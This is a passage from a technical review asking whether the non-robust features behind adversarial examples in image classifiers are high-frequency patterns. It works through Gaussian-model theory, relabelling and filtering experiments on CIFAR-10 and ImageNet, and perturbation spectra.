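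$$W g(\hat{x}) + b \approx W g(x) + b$$

The network that supplied g must then classify the rebuilt image as it classified the original, whatever pattern the search used. A different standard network could classify the image differently, but it probably uses many of the same patterns, because adversarial examples transfer well between networks with the same kind of training.

An adversarially trained network's low accuracy on the non-robust set is nearly as predictable. Each image in that set looks like the photograph where the search began. If the search changed that photograph only slightly, a robust network will, by definition, still predict the photograph's class, which is unrelated to the label.

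A standard network's poor performance on the robust set is more informative, since people can see the right class in those images. Under the patch model, the network does poorly because it barely learned the strong features. But leftover weak features could also cause the errors. The theory replaces weak features with zeros, while a rebuilt photograph may keep faint patterns from the starting picture that point to another class. A network that had learned both kinds of feature could then get the answer wrong because the leftover weak ones outweighed the strong ones. The 16.2% result from next-class relabelling suggests that standard networks do learn some strong features.

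The experiment supports Li and Li's account of training, in which standard and adversarial training lead networks to rely on different patterns, and the patterns from standard training are fragile. It doesn't test their description of the data, because they did not check whether the fragile patterns are spread over many patches, whether each patch contains a complete copy, or how strong the patterns are in brightness steps. Neither the experiment nor the theory tested frequency or texture.

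The curves Li and Li published could also arise if the non-robust features of CIFAR-10 were neither fine detail nor texture. For example, if the features were faint tints, such as a slightly bluer average for ships and a slightly greener one for frogs, representation matching would put those tints into the non-robust set. Standard networks would then classify the set well, and adversarially trained networks would not. To rule this out, one would have to subtract the starting photograph from the rebuilt one and examine the difference.

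### Training without labels

If the fragile patterns are properties of photographs, one might expect any good method of learning from photographs to find them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with three training methods that use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of a picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise. After training with each method on the robust or non-robust set, they used labels to fit a linear classifier to the network's representation.

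Li and colleagues divided the resulting accuracy by the same method's accuracy with the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes, the non-robust set had a ratio of 0.645 with supervised training but 0.141 with a diffusion model. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, not really useful features.

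The numbers are striking, but they don't fully support the conclusion. Li and colleagues let the robust images change without limit and kept the non-robust ones within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from the starting photograph. A method without labels was therefore trained on what looked like ordinary photographs, each with a very faint pattern added, and nothing in its training encouraged it to keep the pattern. The linear classifier then had to predict labels that matched only that pattern. Its failure shows that training without labels tends to discard such patterns, but they can still be in the photographs, and the relabelling experiments indicate that they are.

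Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels. They used a contrastive network to build a dataset starting from noise. Training on this dataset gave 60.02% accuracy with contrastive learning but 18.71% with supervised learning. The two kinds of learning seem to have different non-robust features, with some overlap. An attack on the usual contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy from 78.51% to 70.31%, while a simplified version of the attack lowered it to 33.20%.

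None of this contradicts Li and Li's theorems, which are about supervised training. But their model has only one weak feature per class, while photographs apparently contain several kinds of fragile pattern, and different learners pick up different ones. The frequencies that non-robust features occupy may therefore depend on the learner, even for one dataset.

### Medical images

To test whether fragile predictive patterns are a quirk of the usual benchmarks, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random relabelling experiment on five medical datasets, including X-rays, ultrasound and microscope images of tissue. They shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels and used a WideResNet (WRN-16-8) with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They report balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

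Networks trained only on relabelled adversarial examples scored well above chance on all five datasets. On PathMNIST, the tissue images, such a network reached 59.24% accuracy, where chance is 11%. A standard network reached 88.55% on the same dataset, and an adversarially trained one reached 76.08%. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes, the network trained on relabelled examples reached 81.62%, where chance is 50%.

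This makes it much less likely that the patterns come from how CIFAR-10 was collected. But Mouton and colleagues used only random relabelling, so Goh's objection applies here too, and some of the 59.24% may come from robust features that leaked into the perturbations. Leakage would have to be far larger than Goh measured on CIFAR-10 to account for all of it, though Goh's figure was only a lower bound. Next-class relabelling would settle this.

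Mouton and colleagues also tested the networks on images with added noise, blur, JPEG compression and other damage. The accuracy of the networks trained only on non-robust features fell to slightly above chance on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. Comparing the kinds of damage could have revealed something about frequency, because blur removes fine detail and a change of contrast doesn't. But they averaged the results over all the kinds of damage, so we can't tell whether blur did more harm than the rest.

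### The few frequency measurements

Many researchers treat the link between non-robust features and high frequencies as settled. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) calls it "widely recognized". *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* describes non-robust features as "low-amplitude, high-frequency directions", but its synthetic data follows Li and Li in making non-robust features weaker and more numerous than robust ones.

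Few studies have measured the rebuilt datasets. In *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test images from a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, then mapped how the rebuilt images differed from natural ones at each frequency. The robust versions differed mostly at low frequencies and the non-robust versions mostly at middle frequencies, which doesn't quite fit the common description of non-robust features as high-frequency.

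Wang and colleagues labelled the paper as work in progress, and it is unclear which images they compared. In the caption, they compare the rebuilt images with the starting photographs, but in the text they seem to compare them with the photographs whose representation the search was matching. Only the first comparison isolates what the search added. It also fits the result better, because a non-robust image looks like its starting photograph, and two unrelated photographs would differ mostly at low frequencies. The maps show a general tendency but no percentages.

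Nobody appears to have published a similar spectrum for the relabelled sets. But those sets consist of photographs plus ordinary PGD perturbations against a standard network, so measurements of such perturbations also apply to them.

In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grouped photographs by which networks classified them correctly, without changing any pixels. They ran a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which span 1,000 classes. The standard network alone classified 5,002 of them correctly, and both networks classified 33,071 correctly. The researchers then applied a low-pass filter to the 224-pixel-wide photographs and ran the standard network again.

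The standard network's accuracy on the photographs that only it had classified correctly fell from 100% to 23.7% when the filter removed waves above 30 cycles. Its accuracy on the photographs that both networks had classified correctly was still 85.1% with a milder filter, which removed waves above 50 cycles. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as confirmation that the predictions in the first group depend entirely on high-frequency shortcuts.

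Li and Li's experiment lacks a check like this one, and the result points towards fine detail. "Entirely" is too strong, since almost a quarter of the answers survived the filtering. The two percentages also come from different filters, and the groups probably differ in difficulty. When the robust network gets a photograph wrong, the standard network may get it right by only a small margin, so that almost any damage to the image would change its answer. A fairer comparison would match the groups for confidence, or remove an equal amount of low-frequency content and see whether accuracy falls as far.

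Even then, the result would not carry over directly to CIFAR-10. A 32-pixel image cannot contain frequencies above 16 cycles per image along either axis, so the filter that did so much damage here would keep all the detail that a CIFAR-sized copy of the photograph could show.

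## Why a weak predictive signal might sit in high frequencies

The patch model has no neighbouring pixels, so any link between its weak features and high frequencies must come from photographs. The best argument for a link starts with another synthetic model, in which a feature is fragile because the data vary little along it. Natural images vary least at high frequencies. If those frequencies also help distinguish classes, an accurate classifier will rely on them, and an attacker can erase them with a very small change.

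### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues accompanied their experiments with a model that they could solve exactly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs of each class form a Gaussian cloud:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\, \Sigma)$$

The average input is μ for one class and −μ for the other. The covariance matrix Σ, which both classes share, describes how inputs spread around their class average. The most accurate classifier is

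$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{sign}\left(x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu\right)$$

Σ⁻¹ divides the class difference by the variance along each direction in which the data vary independently. A tiny difference can therefore get a large weight in a direction where the inputs hardly vary.

The attacker's ℓ2 budget takes no account of variance: a change of 0.1 costs the same in every direction. Ilyas and colleagues prove that vulnerability comes from this mismatch. In their theorem the attacker pays a price C for the size of the perturbation. If s_i is the variance in direction i, the attack raises the model's loss by

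$$\sum_i \left[\left(\frac{C s_i}{C s_i - 1}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when every direction has the same variance. With C = 512, a direction with variance 1 adds about 0.004 to the sum, while a direction with variance 1/256 adds 3.

The class difference μ does not appear in this sum. The loss measures how well a Gaussian model fits the attacked inputs, so a low-variance direction adds to the loss even if the two classes are identical along it. The theorem explains why low-variance directions are fragile, but whether they are useful for classification depends on μ.

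Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already made a similar argument for linear classifiers. They measured vulnerability by the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the two class averages. Tilting the decision boundary along a low-variance direction can make adversarial examples arbitrarily strong without reducing accuracy. They regarded the strongest cases as a symptom of overfitting, which a suitable penalty on large weights would prevent. In the Gaussian model, however, even a classifier with unlimited data tilts this way, because the tilt improves its accuracy.

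### Why high frequencies vary least

To apply the model to photographs, one needs to know the directions in which they vary independently. Suppose the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance and direction between them, not on where they are in the picture. For a row of N pixels that wraps around at the ends, let c(r) be the covariance of two pixels r places apart. Multiplying a wave by the covariance matrix gives

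$$\sum_m c(n-m)\, e^{2\pi i k m/N} = \left[\sum_r c(r)\, e^{-2\pi i k r/N}\right] e^{2\pi i k n/N}$$

The result is the same wave times a number. Each wave is therefore an independent direction of variation. The number is the variance along that direction, which equals the average power at that frequency up to a constant factor. In the Gaussian model, the best classifier would divide the class difference at each frequency by the power there.

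This holds only approximately, because photographs don't wrap around and the sky is usually at the top. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, checked it on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most Fourier coefficients were nearly Gaussian, and the powers of 32 randomly chosen waves were almost uncorrelated. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) reports some remaining correlation between coefficients in ImageNet patches and in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

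Under the 1/f² rule, a wave with 16 cycles has 1/256 of the variance of a wave with one cycle. Across the exponents found in natural scenes, the ratio ranges from about 1/84 to 1/7,100. The low-variance directions in grey images are therefore mostly high-frequency ones.

In colour images, a low-frequency pattern such as a faint tint can be a low-variance direction. The red, green and blue values in a photograph tend to rise and fall together, so a gradual shift in hue across the picture has much less variance than a gradual shift in brightness.

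Some experimental evidence supports the claim that low-variance directions are fragile. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers removed the low-variance principal components, the independent directions of variation computed from the data. Attackers then needed much larger changes to fool the classifier.

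### A worked example

The numbers below describe two waves and are illustrative, not measured. "Class difference" means the distance μ from the midpoint between the class averages to either average.

| | Frequency 1 | Frequency 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within a class | 1 | 1/256 |
| Class difference | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Evidence (difference² ÷ variance) | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Weight (difference ÷ variance) | 0.5 | 7.68 |

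A wave's evidence determines how well a classifier can do with it, and evidence from independent waves adds up. The two waves here are almost equally informative. But the classifier gives frequency 16 about 15 times as much weight as frequency 1, and an attacker can cancel the class difference at frequency 16 with a change of 0.03, compared with 0.5 at frequency 1.

With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the four possible classifiers perform as follows:

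| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 only | 69.1% | 65.5% |
| Frequency 16 only | 68.4% | 13.1% |
| Both, with the most accurate weights | 75.6% | 33.8% |
| Both, with adversarially trained weights | 69.8% | 65.6% |

The last row uses another theorem from Ilyas and colleagues. They prove that with small ℓ2 budgets, adversarial training still learns the correct class averages but replaces the covariance with

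$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and 1/λ grows with the budget. The classifier behaves as if every direction were noisier than it is, which has the largest effect where the variance is small. With 1/λ = 0.1, the variance rises from 1 to 1.19 at frequency 1, but about 31-fold, from 0.004 to 0.12, at frequency 16. The weight at frequency 16 drops from 7.68 to 0.25, below the 0.42 at frequency 1. If photographs fit this model, adversarial training should make a network rely less on high frequencies.

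The result doesn't depend on using only two waves. If a group of waves has standard deviation σ and total evidence E, the ℓ2 change needed to cancel its class difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{E}$$

A signal at 16 cycles is therefore 16 times as easy to cancel as a signal at one cycle that provides the same amount of evidence. This is true whether the signal consists of one wave or a hundred.

### When high frequencies carry little evidence

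The example works because its class difference shrinks about as fast as the standard deviation. From frequency 1 to 16, the difference falls by a factor of 17 and the standard deviation by a factor of 16. If the class difference fell by a factor of 256 instead, to about 0.002, the evidence at frequency 16 would be 0.001. The wave would still be easy to change, but a classifier could do almost as well without it.

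A wave can make a classifier vulnerable while barely improving its accuracy. Suppose the difference at frequency 16 is 0.01. That wave then provides about a tenth as much evidence as the wave at frequency 1, but its weight is still five times as large. Adding it to a classifier that uses only frequency 1 raises clean accuracy from 69.1% to 70.0% and lowers accuracy under attack from 65.5% to 51.1%. Mostly high-frequency adversarial perturbations therefore don't show that high frequencies contribute much to a network's accuracy.

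But many weak waves can together provide more evidence than a few strong ones. In a two-dimensional image, the octave from 8 to 16 cycles has about 64 times as many waves as the octave from 1 to 2. If class differences fell as 1/f^1.5, which is faster than the standard deviation falls, a wave at 16 cycles would provide a sixteenth as much evidence as one at 1 cycle. The top octave would still provide eight times as much evidence as the bottom one, and cancelling it would take a change only about a third as large. This is the closest that photographs come to the many weak patches of Li and Li. It also fits the trucks and frogs that Goh studied, where high-frequency directions were nearly useless individually but useful together.

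How quickly class differences fall depends on the dataset. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) split images into principal components and trained networks on either the high-variance or the low-variance ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained on only the top components, with 90% of the pixel variance, reached 45% test accuracy, while one trained on only the bottom components, an overlapping set with 20% of the variance, reached 55%. The low-variance components also did better on the other datasets, except those whose images had no background. In a related linear analysis, backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution each moved class information away from the high-variance components.

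These results suggest that ordinary photographs have plenty of predictive signal in low-variance directions. This signal may not all be high-frequency, because the lowest-variance components of colour images can include gradual changes of hue.

Handwritten digits have no background either, but the linear argument seems to lead to a different result for them. Tanay and Griffin found that the weights of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s looked much like the average 3 minus the average 7. The perturbations that fooled it were mostly low-frequency and easy to see, unlike the mostly high-frequency ones that fooled GoogLeNet, a deep network, on ImageNet. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that the frequencies a deep network is sensitive to also vary with dataset, architecture and training method.

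The assumption about pixel positions creates a more basic problem for the example. If a class looks statistically the same everywhere in the picture, its average image is a uniform colour. A given pixel may show a light hair in one photograph of fur and a dark hair in the next, and these cancel in the average. The class difference μ is then zero at every nonzero frequency, so a linear classifier can use only the overall tint.

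The classes can still differ in the strength of their waves (amplitude) or in how the waves line up (phase). Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, built two synthetic classes with the same average and covariance that differ only in phase. They also trained a small network to distinguish photographs of cotton from photographs of lace. At first the network relied on amplitudes, and swapping the phases between the two classes had little effect on its performance. Later it also used phases.

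High-frequency information of either kind is still easy to change when the waves' amplitude is small. If one texture's waves are 20% stronger than another's, an attacker can remove the difference by changing them by about 20% of their amplitude. Moving a wave's light and dark bands by half a cycle takes a perturbation twice as strong as the wave.

Nonlinear networks can also learn to divide by power, as the linear classifier does. Torralba and Weiss studied contrastive learning on images altered by shifts, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. They proved that a small convolutional network can minimize their Gaussian approximation of the usual loss by measuring the power of several waves and dividing each power by its average. But almost any choice of waves below the blur's cutoff works equally well, so they see no reason to expect these features to help with recognition. As in the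 Gaussian model, a network can amplify weak waves whether or not they are useful.

### Frequencies are not patches

Even if high frequencies are both useful and fragile, they are not confined to one part of the image as weak patches are. Weak and strong patches are in different places, so a network that processes one patch at a time receives only one kind of feature at a time. Each frequency corresponds to a wave that covers the whole image, and every pixel is a sum of all the waves. Blacking out the cat's ears would remove a strong patch and leave the weak patches intact, but it would change the coefficients of both low and high frequencies.

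The vulnerability also has a different cause. Li and Li add the same amount of noise to every slot, and their weak features dominate because there are so many of them. In the Gaussian model, a weak feature gets a large weight because its direction has little noise. Li and Li turned to patches partly because standard training did not produce a fragile classifier in the Gaussian-mixture studies they cite. Those studies don't rule out the frequency argument, which depends on the variance being much smaller in some directions than in others, but a proof about patches doesn't apply to that argument.

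Switching from pixels to waves also changes what an ℓ∞ budget allows, but not what an ℓ2 budget allows. Suppose a grey image has 32 × 32 pixels, and the wave coefficients are scaled so that their squares add up to the same total as the squared pixel changes. An attacker who can change every pixel by ε can then change a typical wave's coefficient by about 29ε. But if the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 1,024 waves, each coefficient moves by at most ε. In the patch model, by contrast, the attacker can change every slot by the full ε at once.

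*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) shows that, for Gaussian data under an ℓ∞ attack, the most accurate linear classifier is also the most robust one only if the classes differ by the same amount in every coordinate it uses, and that amount is at least the attack budget. Data that meet this condition in pixel coordinates may not meet it in frequency coordinates.

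An attack could instead limit each Fourier coefficient. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) constructs such an attack and reports that high-frequency versions succeed with smaller perturbations than low-frequency ones. This attack is closer to the one in the patch model, but researchers don't normally use it to measure robustness with a budget of 8/255.

### A proposition about small changes

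Wang and colleagues gave a shorter argument that doesn't depend on the data. They measured a perturbation by its ℓ1 size, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, and proved that

$$\|x - x'\|_1 \ge |X_0 - X'_0|$$

where X₀ is the Fourier coefficient at frequency zero, the sum of all the pixel values. They conclude that changing low frequencies forces a larger change in the image, while changing high frequencies does not, so an attacker who wants a small perturbation should aim for high frequencies.

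The inequality is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Each coefficient is a sum of pixel values multiplied by numbers of absolute size 1, so the triangle inequality gives the same bound at every frequency:

$$\|x - x'\|_1 \ge |X_k - X'_k| \quad \text{for every } k$$

For example, in a row of 1,024 pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.01 gives a perturbation with an ℓ1 size of 10.24 and changes the coefficient at frequency zero by 10.24. Alternately brightening and darkening pixels by 0.01 gives the same ℓ1 size and changes the coefficient at the highest frequency by 10.24, so changing the high-frequency coefficient by the same amount doesn't take a smaller perturbation.

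If attackers do favour high frequencies, then, this inequality is not the reason.

### Weak features labelled high-frequency

Some researchers use the correspondence without arguing for it. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi calls non-robust features high-frequency and cites Li and Li for the contrast in amplitude and density. Engstrom and colleagues were more careful in 2019. They wrote that two commentators' evidence that networks can learn from high frequencies alone "nicely complements" their own findings, but they did not redefine non-robust features in terms of frequency.

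In Elimadi's synthetic data, the robust and weak features differ only in amplitude. Each input is a list of 100 numbers, most of them zero. The program picks 30 positions at random for the robust features and multiplies their values by 6.0, then multiplies the other 70 by 0.2. Because the positions have no spatial arrangement, a feature has no spatial frequency. The weak features also aren't "high-frequency" in the sense of occurring often, since every feature is equally likely to be nonzero.

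The task also differs from classification because there are no labels for a feature to predict. A small network compresses the 100 numbers to 20 and is trained to reconstruct them. During adversarial training, half of the loss comes from attacked inputs, whose perturbations have an ℓ2 norm of at most 10% of the average input length. When about 10% of the features are active, that limit is roughly 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature can take.

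Elimadi calls the setup an approximation and leaves real models to future work. The adversarially trained network dropped all the weak features, which supports the claim that adversarial training discards signals that are small compared with the budget. The result would have been the same if the weak features had represented broad, faint tints.

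## Classifying images from high frequencies alone

A direct way to test whether high frequencies in photographs predict the class is to remove the low frequencies and check whether a network can still classify the images. The filtered images look almost blank to a person.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split each CIFAR-10 image x into two parts that add up to the original:

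$$x = x_l + x_h$$

The low-frequency part x_l contains every wave within a radius r of frequency zero, and the high-frequency part x_h contains the rest. At r = 12, the low part has 441 of the 1,024 waves in each colour channel.

They trained a ResNet-18 on whole images and tested it on the low-frequency and high-frequency parts separately. For the eight test images they show, the network classifies the original and the high-frequency part correctly but misclassifies the low-frequency part, which looks nearly identical to the original to a person. They chose these eight to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how often it happens. The network may also have used the outlines that remain after high-pass filtering.

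To check whether x_h was just noise, they also split the images with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard denoising method, and found far fewer images that behaved like these eight. They concluded that the network uses more than random noise.

They report that an object detector trained on whole photographs from COCO scored 35.6% overall on the usual precision measure. With a split at r = 128, it scored 27.5% on the low-frequency parts and 10.7% on the high-frequency parts. If high frequencies were the patch model's weak features, the detector should have done much better on the high-frequency parts than on the low-frequency ones.

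### What people can see

Wang, Wu and colleagues base their argument on the assumption that people perceive only x_l, while a network perceives both x_l and x_h. A network trained on human labels may then learn to use x_h, which would make its mistakes baffling to people.

This is wrong as a general claim about human vision. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed people high-pass filtered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among 16 categories. People were more accurate than three standard networks by a fairly wide margin.

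People don't use all frequencies below a cutoff either. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, added noise to photographs one frequency band at a time and measured how much it took to spoil recognition. Their 14 human participants were sensitive to noise in a band one octave wide. The 76 networks had bands two to four times as wide, extending both lower and higher than the human one. Noise outside the human band can therefore disrupt a network without bothering a person, but some of that noise is low-frequency. Also, masking a band with noise gives different results in people from removing the band.

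The assumption is more accurate for brief glimpses. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) found that a low-pass filter approximates human contrast sensitivity fairly well when an image appears for 200 milliseconds. With longer viewing, sensitivity peaks at intermediate frequencies. They also blurred the test images for a version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. This raised the agreement between its errors and human errors, measured by a score that corrects for chance, from 0.28 to 0.37.

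Whether a frequency is high for the eye depends on the size of the picture on the retina. The images in that benchmark were 3 degrees wide. At that size, 12 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image come to four cycles per degree, which people with normal sight resolve easily. The high-frequency part is hard to see mainly because its contrast is low, and raising the contrast makes it visible.

### The corollary and its budget

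A second assumption is that for some image the network's answer changes when the high frequencies go, so that f(x) ≠ f(x_l). From the two assumptions, Wang, Wu and colleagues derive a conflict between accuracy and robustness. A person gives x and x_l the same label. The network gives them different labels, so at least one of its answers is wrong. If it is right about x, then x_l is an adversarial example, provided that the budget is large enough to reach it:

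$$\varepsilon > d(x, x_l)$$

The network therefore can't be both accurate and robust on that image, whatever distance d one uses.

The proof hardly depends on frequency, because any altered image that keeps its label and changes the network's prediction could replace x_l. The result also concerns only one network and one image. A different network could classify both versions of the image correctly, so the corollary doesn't show that accuracy and robustness conflict in general.

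This requires a large budget, because d(x, x_l) is the size of everything the filter removes. Suppose the pixel values in a colour CIFAR-10 image have a standard deviation of 0.2. If only 1% of the energy in that variation lies beyond r = 12, the ℓ2 distance between x and x_l is 1.1, more than twice the common budget of 0.5. Under the 1/f² rule, about 12% of the energy would lie there, and the distance would be 3.9.

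The sharpest edges in an image determine how large an ℓ∞ budget is needed to remove its high frequencies. In a picture with a black left half and a white right half, removing the waves above 12 cycles changes the pixels beside the edge by an eighth of the brightness range, or 32 steps, which is four times the usual budget of eight.

The corollary is valid, but real attacks succeed with perturbations much smaller than those it covers. PGD with a budget of 0.03, about eight steps, cut the accuracy of the group's own standard network from 85.6% to 0.3%. An attacker can reverse a cue without deleting all the detail around it.

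### Training on one part and testing on the whole

Wang, Wu and colleagues also trained new networks on only the low frequencies or only the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images, then tested them on whole images, where chance accuracy is 10%.

| Radius r | Waves in the low part | Trained on low parts | Trained on high parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 197 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 441 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
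| 16 | 795 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

They infer that the link between low frequencies and labels generalizes much better, which would explain why networks learn it first. Early in ordinary training, a network could correctly classify about 40% of the training images from their low parts at r = 4. This order of learning counts against equating high frequencies with Li and Li's weak features, because a network learns those features first in the patch model.

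The near-chance results in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because the networks trained on high parts may have learned a real signal that they could not use in the test. These networks classified 94% to 99% of their own training images correctly. However, they may also have memorised those images, since the same group found that a ResNet-18 can fit shuffled labels.

Whole photographs are a much harder test for a network trained on high parts than for one trained on low parts. Under the 1/f² rule, the low part at r = 12 has about seven times the energy of the high part, even excluding average brightness. A whole photograph therefore resembles the low-part training images with some faint detail added. A network trained on high parts has to classify the photograph from fine detail overlaid with a much stronger pattern, of a kind absent from its training data. The experimenters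 also rescaled the filtered images to the normal pixel range, so the fine detail was probably stronger in training than in the test photographs.

Networks often fail at this kind of switch. Geirhos and colleagues trained each network on one type of distortion. Each network beat people on that distortion, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) performed at chance on another kind of random noise that looked much the same to people.

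### Training and testing on the same frequencies

Yin and colleagues avoided the switch by applying the same filter in training and in testing. They used ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%.

| | Wang, Wu and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | ImageNet, 224 pixels wide |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Test images | Whole | Filtered as in training |
| Accuracy from high frequencies | 9–20% | Above 50% |
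| Accuracy from low frequencies | 62–77% | Above 30% with severe blurring |

When only high frequencies were kept, the remaining detail was so faint that each image's contrast had to be rescaled to make it visible in print. Images with only low frequencies looked like simple blobs of colour. As the filtering became more severe, accuracy fell much faster when low frequencies were removed than when high ones were.

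The two sets of results are compatible because the groups measured different things. Yin's group measured how much a network can learn about the class from fine detail, while Wang's group measured whether a network that has learned from fine detail still classifies images correctly when the coarse content is restored. Fine detail can be highly predictive even if the network fails when the coarse content is restored.

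Low-pass results on CIFAR-10 from Yin's and Wang's groups, which both kept about 200 waves, help show how much the protocol matters. Yin's network lost about four points of accuracy, from 96.3% to 92.4%, when the same filter was used in training and testing. Wang's network, trained on filtered images but tested on whole ones, lost 14 points, from 85.6% to 71.5%. The networks and training recipes also differ, so the protocol accounts for only part of this gap.

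CIFAR-10 needs its own measurement because its small images lack the finest detail. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) divided frequencies into narrow bands, then trained and tested networks on CIFAR-10 images filtered the same way. Removing the six lowest bands, up to about 2.5 cycles, raised accuracy by 0.6 points, but removing more made it fall sharply. When the training images were unfiltered, the 22 lowest bands contributed about equally to accuracy. Those bands end at about 10.5 cycles, so all of them count as "low" in a split at r = 12. The signal that matters most for CIFAR-10 therefore seems to lie at much lower frequencies than the barely visible detail in Wang's eight examples.

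### Predictive frequencies that are not fragile

Yin and colleagues call the faint ImageNet patterns non-robust, but this experiment measured only how well the patterns predict the label. It didn't test whether an attacker can erase them within the budget. Their low contrast makes erasing them plausible but doesn't prove it's possible, since an attacker may have to change many faint details at once. The experiment also doesn't show that an ordinary network, trained on whole images, uses these patterns when coarse content is available.

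Research on frequency shortcuts comes closer to testing what ordinary networks use. A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies, high or low, that is enough for a network to recognise a particular class. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for these shortcuts in networks trained on ten ImageNet classes. They removed one frequency at a time from the test images of a class, recorded how much the loss rose, and kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised it most.

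Given only those frequencies, a ResNet-18 recognised 80% of zebras, compared with 96% when given whole images, and 54% of container ships, compared with 94%. It recognised no wagons. When the experimenters kept only the container-ship frequencies in pictures of other classes, the network classified 19% of them as container ships.

Some of these shortcuts corresponded to texture and others to shape. In synthetic images, networks first learned the class with the most distinctive frequency band, whether that band was the lowest or the highest, so high frequencies are not inherently easier cues than low ones.

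In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for combinations of frequencies that networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes use as shortcuts. They found some in both convolutional networks and transformers. The strongest was for window screens, which a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the time in whole photographs but 94% of the time when only about 5% of the frequencies remained.

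They then attacked the networks with a single gradient step and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. All four networks were more accurate on classes with shortcuts than on the others, especially where the shortcuts were strong. The researchers attribute this to most of the shortcuts being textures, which adversarial noise hardly alters. A window screen's high-contrast grid would fit this explanation, since an attacker with a small budget can't erase it.

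This is the most direct evidence here that a narrow, predictive set of frequencies can be robust, but it has two weaknesses. The networks were also more accurate on the shortcut classes before the attack, so those images may just have been easier to classify. The attack also used only a single gradient step, which makes it weak. PGD on classes matched for clean accuracy would be a fairer test.

Networks can also neglect fine detail that would make them more accurate. Şirin and colleagues studied datasets in which texture defines the classes, such as tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. ResNet-50s trained on them relied mostly on a few very low frequencies. For the ground images, removing the lowest band, which contains only the image's average colour, from both training and test images raised accuracy from 69.0% to 76.0%, averaged over six training settings.

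The researchers fitted a linear classifier to larger pretrained models' representations of the ground images. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by up to 1.5 points with DINOv2 and at first made little difference with the much larger DINOv3, but it sharply reduced accuracy with CLIP.

Fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, cut the accuracy of the ResNet-50s on texture datasets by as much as 70 points, while a mild blur had little effect. The most easily disrupted cue on these datasets was average colour, which is neither high-frequency nor a texture. But fog changes an image far more than an adversarial budget allows, so this result doesn't make average colour a non-robust feature in the strict sense.

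## The frequencies of adversarial perturbations, before and after adversarial training

Filtering experiments measure how well a range of frequencies predicts the class, but not how small a perturbation can change the content in that range. Adversarial perturbations give evidence about this. To cancel a feature, a perturbation has to contain the feature's pattern with the sign reversed. If the non-robust features of photographs were high-frequency, perturbations against a standard network would have most of their power at high frequencies, and adversarial training would move that power to lower frequencies.

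### Fourier heat maps

Yin and colleagues began with noise that no attacker had designed. They added a single wave to test images and counted the errors. Each wave U has an ℓ2 length of 1, and its Fourier transform is zero everywhere except at one frequency (i, j) and the mirror-image position, which a real-valued wave also needs. The noisy image is

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

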